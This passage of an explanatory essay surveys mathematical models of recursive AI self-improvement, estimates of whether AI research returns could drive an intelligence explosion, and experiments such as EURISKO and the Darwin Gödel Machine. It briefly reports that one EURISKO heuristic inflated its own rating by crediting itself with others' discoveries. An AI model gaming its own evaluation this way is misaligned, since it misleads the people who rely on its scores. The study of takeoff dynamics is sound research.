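A curve with a singularity can stay far below one without for years. After 15 years, the double exponential has passed 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, while the curve with p = 1.1 stands at about 1,700. Squaring the logarithm in the double exponential's equation produces a singularity, on the same date as for A². Ord shows that multiplying by further logarithms, such as log(log A), gives a triple exponential, a quadruple exponential and so on, all without a singularity. Raising the last of these factors to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

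Kurzweil preferred A log A. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, he doubted that anyone could justify a power above 1 and used the value of a network to argue for the logarithm. He thought a network's value to each of its n members grows only with log n, so its total value grows with n log n. In Ord's version for research, each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of others to learn from. Ord thinks growth would seldom follow such a narrow form, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily push it below A log A.

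Kurzweil's argument is about the value of a network, and he would still need to show that knowledge grows in proportion to that value. His objection to infinite knowledge also doesn't favor the double exponential, because a finite world can't hold 10⁸⁰ times today's knowledge either.

### Computers that design computers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing. His model tracks the size of the computer science community, c, which includes AI systems, and the computing power a dollar buys, x. Both start at 1:

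dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, a constant budget R buys more artificial researchers per year as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size. Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

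The squared term makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much computing as the whole human community provides. Solomonoff's dates for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 were 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years after the start. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. The exact solutions are 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so the second decimals he gave were not meaningful.

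He expected ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million in about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely. He also warned that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, had arrived in time.

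Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived a similar result from fewer assumptions. He assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it had in practice. If computers do the research instead, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, this means dV/dt = V², which is the simple equation with p = 2, and speed grows hyperbolically instead of exponentially.

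Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He then tried making speed only proportional to knowledge, which gave exponential growth. But better technology gives both faster computers and more of them, so he also tried making total computing power proportional to the square of knowledge, and the model again produced a singularity. He had expected such modest assumptions to give slower growth.

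### From human researchers to AI labour

Neither model says much about whether discoveries get harder to make. The economist Charles Jones built this into an equation for technological progress in 1995, and many recent models of AI research start from it. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed team's percentage rate of progress halves each time technology improves fourfold.

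If the number of researchers, L, is constant and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. If L grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate λn/β, which is how Jones explained the steady growth of the past.

To turn this into a model of self-improvement, modelers let AI systems do all the research and take A to be software efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a fixed amount of computing yields. With C for the amount of computing, the research labour is

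L = CA

Twice the computing runs twice as many AI researchers, and so does software that needs half as much computing per researcher. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

A now affects progress in two ways, by providing more researchers and by leaving them harder problems. If C is fixed, everything in front of A is constant and this is the simple equation again, with

p = 1 + λ − β

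So p is above 1 when λ is larger than β. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, expresses the same condition as r above 1. (Some papers, Ord's among them, use the letter r for the exponent p, which is a different number.) The two quantities answer different questions, since

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

The ratio determines whether a singularity occurs, but the date also depends on β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 in one model, and λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2 in another. The ratio is 1.5 in both, but p is 1.2 in the first and 1.1 in the second. If growth starts at 35% a year, the first model reaches infinity after 14 years and the second after 29.

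Progress continues even when r is below 1. If computing grows at a steady rate g, efficiency settles into exponential growth at the rate λg/(β − λ), which can be faster than g. If r is exactly 1, the same growth in computing produces a double exponential, because the percentage growth rate of A rises exponentially as C does. Assuming fixed compute therefore isolates the effect of software alone, but it also leaves out possible shortages of computing for experiments. The values of λ and β in AI research are an empirical question.

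### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky had asked the underlying question in 2013 without choosing an equation. He wanted to know the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to develop larger or faster brains and better algorithms. There is an argument for each of the three cases in his comparison with a nuclear reactor.

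Self-improvement could fizzle because many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. If w units of work produce an improvement of log w, reinvesting the improvement hardly helps. For example, if w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, and adding it to the work raises the next gain only to 6.915. Self-improvement could instead speed up gradually, like the world economy, which has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially. Any one AI would at first be a small participant in that economy. The argument for an explosion is that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI systems could make the equivalent changes to themselves, so their growth should be much faster than the economy's.

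Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power growing at its historical pace even after machines had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that such machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. He argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, so engineers who worked much faster should speed up the trend. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, and the first doubling took 18 months, each later doubling would take half as long as the one before, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

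He didn't believe that figure, but he used it to challenge skeptics to describe how the difficulty of improving chips rises with progress. He expected that any regular curve that prevented an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had achieved less than exponential growth.

Jones's equation is a counterexample. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, technology grows exponentially at 5% a year, but AI researchers running on fixed computing power would not produce an explosion. Yudkowsky's challenge works only if research effort was constant, and he knew that Intel's had grown exponentially. But he also noted that the computing power of Intel's chips had doubled faster than Intel's investment. In Jones's equation, technology grows r times as fast as the number of researchers, so if investment is a fair measure of research effort, this suggests that r is above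 1 for chips.

Yudkowsky's precedents follow different patterns. Chess programs gained strength linearly as their computing power grew exponentially, while evolution didn't need exponentially more time to produce each major advance in human ancestors. He concluded that no single growth law covers them all, and that a useful model has to represent the causes in each case. That is a better goal than choosing one precedent, but his paper leaves building such a model as an open problem.

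### What A measures

In the research equation, a tenfold rise in A gives ten times as many AI researchers, or the same number working ten times as fast, but does not make them any smarter. Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound on an actual intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more useful.

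To put intelligence itself into the equation, a modeler would have to assign numbers to it, and different scales give different curves. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and both descriptions of their progress are equally correct.

The value of p depends on the scale too. Replacing A with A² halves p − 1, so a p of 2 becomes 1.5. It also doubles the initial growth rate, and the date of the singularity stays the same. Taking the logarithm of A doesn't move the date either, because the logarithm rises without limit when A does. A claim that growth is faster than exponential may therefore be true on only one scale, while a claim of a singularity holds on a much wider range of scales.

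A measure of AI ability can become infinite without the ability itself becoming unlimited. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100%, a level it could actually reach. He thinks METR's time horizon resembles this measure, so even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses. Even with unlimited software efficiency, some abilities might improve less than others, especially in fields where a computer can't easily check whether an answer is good.

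### Rounds that take time

In the continuous equations, each gain immediately starts to produce further gains. But an AI system can't benefit from a better training method until someone has used the method to train a new model. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. A continuous equation works well enough when rounds are short, as when a microphone 30 meters from its loudspeaker feeds back about every tenth of a second. But in AI development, a round can take months for a new training method and decades for a new way to manufacture chips.

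The speed explosion based on Solomonoff's idea already has separate rounds, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on until the singularity at year 4. Suppose that no round can take less than three months:

| Year | Speed, no minimum round | Speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
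| 6 | no value | 8,192 |

The three-month minimum has no effect until year 3.75. At year 4 speed has risen 32-fold, and from then on it doubles four times a year, or 16-fold annually. This growth is exponential, so the model no longer has a singularity, but it is still fast. The later growth rate depends on the length of the shortest round. A minimum of one month would give an overwhelming 4,096-fold a year, while a minimum of one year would give a more familiar 2-fold.

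In August 2026, Ord published a theorem about all models of this kind. It states that capability has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many rounds there are.
- Capability eventually exceeds every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't raise it above that ceiling. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds take place before a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

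Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other, which leads to odd results. Ord describes a system whose rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and which multiplies its capability A by 2^A in every round. Those times have no finite total, so there is no singularity. Yet if the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, a little over two years. In his other system, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. This system gains about 2 in its first four rounds and only about 415 by year 99, but its capability becomes infinite at about year 101 because its round times have a finite total.

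The theorem rules out a singularity whenever rounds have a minimum length above zero, no matter how much each round achieves. This is easy to miss in data on doubling times, because the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the rounds stay equally long, if each round achieves enough. Growth can still be very fast. With dA/dt = A² and time in years, a capability of 1 becomes infinite after one year. If A instead rises by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million in the fifth year.

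Whether there is a minimum length for a round is an engineering question. Some loops are already very short. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it instructions and tools. Ord expects the gains from such a loop to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He thinks it plausible that growth will first speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then continue as a faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This seems more realistic than a hyperbola, but we can't use a theorem about infinitely many rounds to work out how short the shortest round will be.

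Ord's forecast goes further than his theorem. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. The mathematics doesn't rule out an explosion in the sense of a rapid rise in capability, and he adds in the paper that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would put a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

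### Beyond the range of the data

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from records of capability and resources, by measuring how steeply the logarithm of the rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of capability. They treat an estimate above 1 as a warning. Such an estimate is weak evidence of a singularity, because Ord's convergence test uses an integral over every level of A up to infinity, and the records cover only the levels reached so far. For example, if A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A stays finite at every date, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola.

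The earlier hyperbola with p = 2 starts at 1 and initially grows at 35% a year. It triples in 1.9 years and becomes infinite after 2.86. If growth instead turns exponential when A reaches 3, continuing at the rate it has reached, A is only 8 after 2.86 years and grows less than threefold a year. If the change comes when A reaches 100, A is 272 after the same time and doubles every week.

A forecaster who estimates p after 1.9 years has the same data in all three cases, and more exact measurements wouldn't help her tell them apart. The data can show that growth has been speeding up, but whether she forecasts an A of 8, 272 or infinity a year later depends on how far she assumes the equation continues to hold.

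## Estimating whether research returns are high enough

According to the research equation, AI systems that did all the research on a fixed amount of computing would produce a finite-time singularity if the returns ratio r were above 1. Nobody has yet been able to watch such systems work, so economists estimate r from periods when people did the research. When research input grows at a steady rate, the equation makes technology settle into growing r times as fast, which gives

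r = λ/β = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of research input)

r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. If research staff double every year and software efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

For AI software, the output is how much less computing newer methods need to reach the same score as older ones. The input is a count of papers or staff, or a mixture of staff and computing. People can observe these figures at least roughly, but the estimate also needs assumptions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that software has improved at a constant rate, because they have only an average rate for each field and not a yearly record. Applying the result to an intelligence explosion also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the effective research labour. It also means using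 an equation written for economies growing by a few percent a year on inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

A steady record gives only this ratio, not λ and β separately, so it isn't enough to determine the date of a singularity, which also depends on β.

### Harder ideas in computer chips

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to keep accelerating for long because good ideas get harder to find. The best-known evidence for that premise comes from Nicholas Bloom and other economists in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

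The research equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. This difficulty prevents an explosion only if it pushes r below 1. For chips, density doubled about 20 times over about four decades while research effort doubled just over four times, which puts r at about 5.

However, that figure makes the case for an explosion in software look stronger than it is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom's team measured research input in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only labour grows, r is lower. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI nears computational and physical limits. Thorstad is therefore right about the very long run, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

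### Estimates for AI software

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early estimate for software, using the ratings of chess programs over time. They put r at 0.83, which would mean that self-improvement fizzles. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast several areas of software had improved with how fast their research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision.

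Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They estimated r with Bayesian inference, which starts from an assumed range of values (the prior) and adjusts it to the data. Their estimates must depend partly on the prior because the data include only one growth rate per field. Tadepalli (2026) made the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in staff at AI companies. The table draws on his survey of earlier work and on Chan and colleagues.

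| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | at least 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
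| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the seven estimates are not independent. Two concern the same field, several share data on algorithmic progress, and Ho worked on four (the chess estimate and the three with Whitfill). An error common to all seven, such as a poor measure of research input, would not make them disagree.

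Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields rather than making a new estimate. This gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

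A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, but Jones's equation caps λ at 1 to reflect duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. However, Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure depends on the exponents as well as the ratio. If r stays at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

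Li and colleagues also use an r of 1.386, with a 90% credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094 taken from a note in Chan and colleagues' paper. That interval is for computer vision alone, where the central value is 1.26. Progress slows down if r is at the bottom of the interval and explodes if it is at the top, and just above 1 a small change in r can move the predicted date of the singularity by years. If the uncertainty is log-normal, as Li and colleagues assume for illustration, the interval implies about a three-in-four chance that r is above 1. That probability is conditional on the equation and on how Ho and Whitfill measured both its inputs.

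### How fast software improves

Published rates of efficiency gain differ far more than the estimates of r suggest. The table converts several of these rates to an r by dividing each by the same growth in research staff, 2.4-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's baseline for AI companies since late 2022.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model innovations that help equally at any scale, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
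| Computing needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency, as Chan and colleagues assume it | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
| Price of running a model at a fixed level of performance | 9- to 900-fold | 2.6 to 7.9 |

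The last row doesn't belong in an estimate of r. Prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper and companies change what they charge. They also fall because companies spend extra computing on training a small model, which then costs less to run. That shifts computing from running the model to training it without making the whole process more efficient.

The first row raises a more awkward problem, because past software progress depended on rising computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. About 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training, and the rest contributed only 2.6-fold. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but fairly little in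 small ones. Chan and colleagues think this dependence on scale biases estimates of r upward for a period when computing power is fixed.

The size of an automated workforce depends on the computing needed to run a model, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can have, but most studies of r measure the computing needed for training. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fourth row and a sixth to each of the first three, which produces a gain of about 2.5-fold a year and his r of 1.07. These weights are a matter of judgment, and dropping the first row while keeping the other weights in proportion would raise r to about 1.26. He also divides rates that mostly come from the decade before 2023 by staff growth since then, so the periods don't match.

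The estimate of r depends just as much on how research input is measured. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the sector grow at about 23% a year. With that slower growth and the same efficiency gain, r would be 4.4. If research input also includes the computing used for experiments, r is 0.8.

Each of these measures leaves something out. A count of papers on language models misses residual connections, which the transformer's designers took from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research that OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a complete count would raise r, because academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies. Most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's main training, which again suggests that r is higher. We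 can't reliably estimate the size of any of these corrections, so we can't add them up to determine whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

### When computing doesn't grow

Researchers need computing to test their ideas. If AI systems multiplied research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be unable to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, researchers and computing are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. A high elasticity means more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

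A standard formula combines computing K and labour L, here with equal weights, as

research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, the research input becomes:

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
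| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research input, so a software-only singularity is impossible however high r is, though a large speed-up may still be possible. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, the third row, and concludes that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. But with tenfold labour, it is hard to tell that row from the one above, which has no ceiling, so data from the early stages of automation would be of little help in estimating the limit.

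In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got two contradictory estimates of the elasticity. When they counted all the computing that AI companies used for research, the estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that researchers and computing were good substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to stay close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, so the second result is effectively zero. Better algorithms don't remove the computing bottleneck in the second version, because they make experiments and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion.

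The disagreement depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might find ways to do it better. But Henry Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports research from his team at the University of Chicago suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing to find and check. That would count against a software-only explosion, because the discoveries that need little computing would be minor.

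An elasticity of exactly 1 imposes no ceiling, but even this case changes the conclusion. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which makes computing 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader range of research costs, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, about two-thirds, as computing's share of research input. If only labour grows, only the remaining third of the input responds, so the condition for an explosion becomes r/3 > 1. Their estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The upper end of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07, just above the threshold.

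They propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and recording how much each group discovers. The most important test, whether an innovation works at the largest scale, would need the resources of a frontier company.

More computing wouldn't remove every limit. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute at any moment, but its additional parameter is even harder to estimate.

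### Tasks that only people can do

The estimates so far describe what would happen once AI does all the research. Until then, people would still do some of it, and the slowest tasks could hold up the rest. Tadepalli models this by dividing research into many tasks and separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks.

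He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, a value from an earlier model of the economy. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour then raises research output only about sixfold, because researchers can move all their effort to the other half but still have to do it themselves. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. AI has to keep getting more capable to raise this limit, and more efficient to supply enough labour to approach it. An explosion requires a returns ratio above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

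Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, then calculates how much human working time goes to the longer tasks. In his baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work, and the capability ratio is 3.45. But the 60% comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks of more than one hour lowers the 60% to 30% and the ratio to about 1.4.

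He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli says 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. Breaking the draws down by the rate of efficiency gains is more useful than the total. Explosions occurred in none of the slowest fifth of draws and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model. But the model leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't show how much resolving uncertainty about that computing would help.

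*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the feedback to the whole economy. Its model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. This depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

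The team's column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks if every sector is automated equally. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward that threshold as automating a task in ordinary production, because hardware research has had such high returns. Long-run growth rises slowly at first, doubling when 8% of tasks are automated and becoming unlimited at 13%.

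A figure as low as 13% depends on assuming an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that bottlenecks would dampen growth, because as AI labour becomes abundant, output depends increasingly on the tasks that only people can do, and each further addition of AI labour achieves less. Davidson and colleagues accept that this matters but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability ratio is an attempt to estimate the speed required in AI research. No comparable measurement exists for the rest of the economy, where much of the work is physical and METR's tasks are a poor guide.

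### Below the threshold and just above it

An economy that has crossed the threshold could look ordinary for decades. If an economy grows at 3% a year now and follows the simple growth equation with p = 1.1, its finite-time singularity is 333 years away. After 30 years, its growth rate has risen only to 3.3%, a change that ordinary good or bad years would hide. With p = 1.5, growth reaches 5.5% in the same time. Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years in one simulation, but in that simulation AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and there are no bottlenecks.

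A feedback loop can also speed up progress a good deal without being able to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold for a self-sustaining loop as the point where AI systems can keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is compatible with a loop on either side of that threshold. Chan and colleagues report from Cunningham and colleagues' work that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the threshold, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

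Outsiders can't properly estimate how close research returns are to being high enough, because companies don't disclose how they divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. OpenAI's 2024 budget gives a rough idea of spending on the first two before AI systems did much of the research.

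## Measuring programs that improve themselves

Estimates from industry data are based on research done by people. In runs of self-improving programs, software makes the improvements, and each round gets a score. These runs are tiny compared with a research field, but researchers can use them to test directly whether each gain makes the next one easier, as an intelligence explosion requires.

### Turning a run into a graph

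Reading a graph of a run requires knowing what changes from round to round. It might be the instructions and tools that a program gives to a language model, or the code that trains some other model. The rest stays fixed, usually including the language model, the tests and the rule for which versions to keep. The vertical axis shows the score. The horizontal axis can show rounds, hours or computing used, and this choice can change the shape of the curve.

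Suppose a program starts with a score of 10 and gains 10 points every round. Its operators quadruple the number of machines each round, and each round takes half as long as the last.

| Round | Score | Hours taken | Machines | Machine-hours | Points per hour | Points per machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
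| 4 | 50 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 | 256 | 256 | 10 | 0.04 |

The scores form a straight line when plotted against rounds. Plotted against hours, they speed up so sharply that the curve heads for a finite-time singularity at hour 32, an hour after the fifth round ends. Plotted against machine-hours, they slow down, with every ten points requiring twice as much computing as the ten before. The acceleration came from the extra machines the operators added, and the figures give no evidence that the program got better at improving itself.

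A score with a ceiling can hide acceleration. If the score is a percentage, progress has to slow down near 100% even if the program is still getting better at improving itself.

A control run is therefore more informative than the shape of the curve. In the control run, the original version of the program makes all the changes, with the same amount of computing and the same number of rounds. If the improved versions find gains that the original can't, earlier gains have made later ones easier.

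### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, the best-known early program of this kind, at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Its predecessor, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics and ran out of interesting discoveries as its concepts outgrew those heuristics. Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics.

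In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of the game Traveller with a fleet of spaceships that EURISKO had helped design. He won, and won again in 1982 under changed rules. But he had gone through the program's results himself and thrown out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. One of the program's heuristics also inflated its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other valuable heuristics.

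The gains did not continue. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's early success to the close match between mathematics and Lisp, the language in which it stored concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program often produced a meaningful new concept, but as the programs grew longer, fewer changes produced anything useful. Lenat later concluded that EURISKO's main limit was a lack of everyday knowledge, not computing time, and he spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand. On his account, each gain made the next one harder, but he doesn't say how quickly the difficulty grew.

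### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

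After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported bugs in real open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at each task and choosing the best. Making several attempts takes more computing than making one, so part of the gain came from using more computing on each task.

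Zhang and colleagues included the right control, a run in which the original agent made all the changes. Scores in that run rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. That alone isn't acceleration, because a better improver may only offset the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

Selection could account for some of the rise, because the reported scores came from the same tasks that guided the search. Suppose 80 equally good agents each have a 20% chance of solving any of 60 tasks. The best of them will typically solve about 20, or 33%, so the best score so far would rise by 13 points without any improvement in the agents. Most of the improvement still looks real, because the actual rise was much larger and the control run had the same advantage. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored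 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never worked on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run. Afterwards the team replaced it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the best agent's score to 59.5% but left the original agent at 19.0%. A run that holds the model fixed can therefore miss gains that need both a newer model and a rewritten agent. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the model, tools and feedback are fixed, one unchanging program could in principle simulate the whole process, including the rewrites. Rewriting may still make an agent much faster or more reliable, but it can't let the system compute anything beyond what those fixed resources allow.

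### Measuring the ability to improve

An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good successors. For this reason, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by a team at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, rates an agent by the results of all its descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Another later system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). A run of this kind has no natural rounds, so its graph would need to show hours or the amount of computing used on the horizontal axis.

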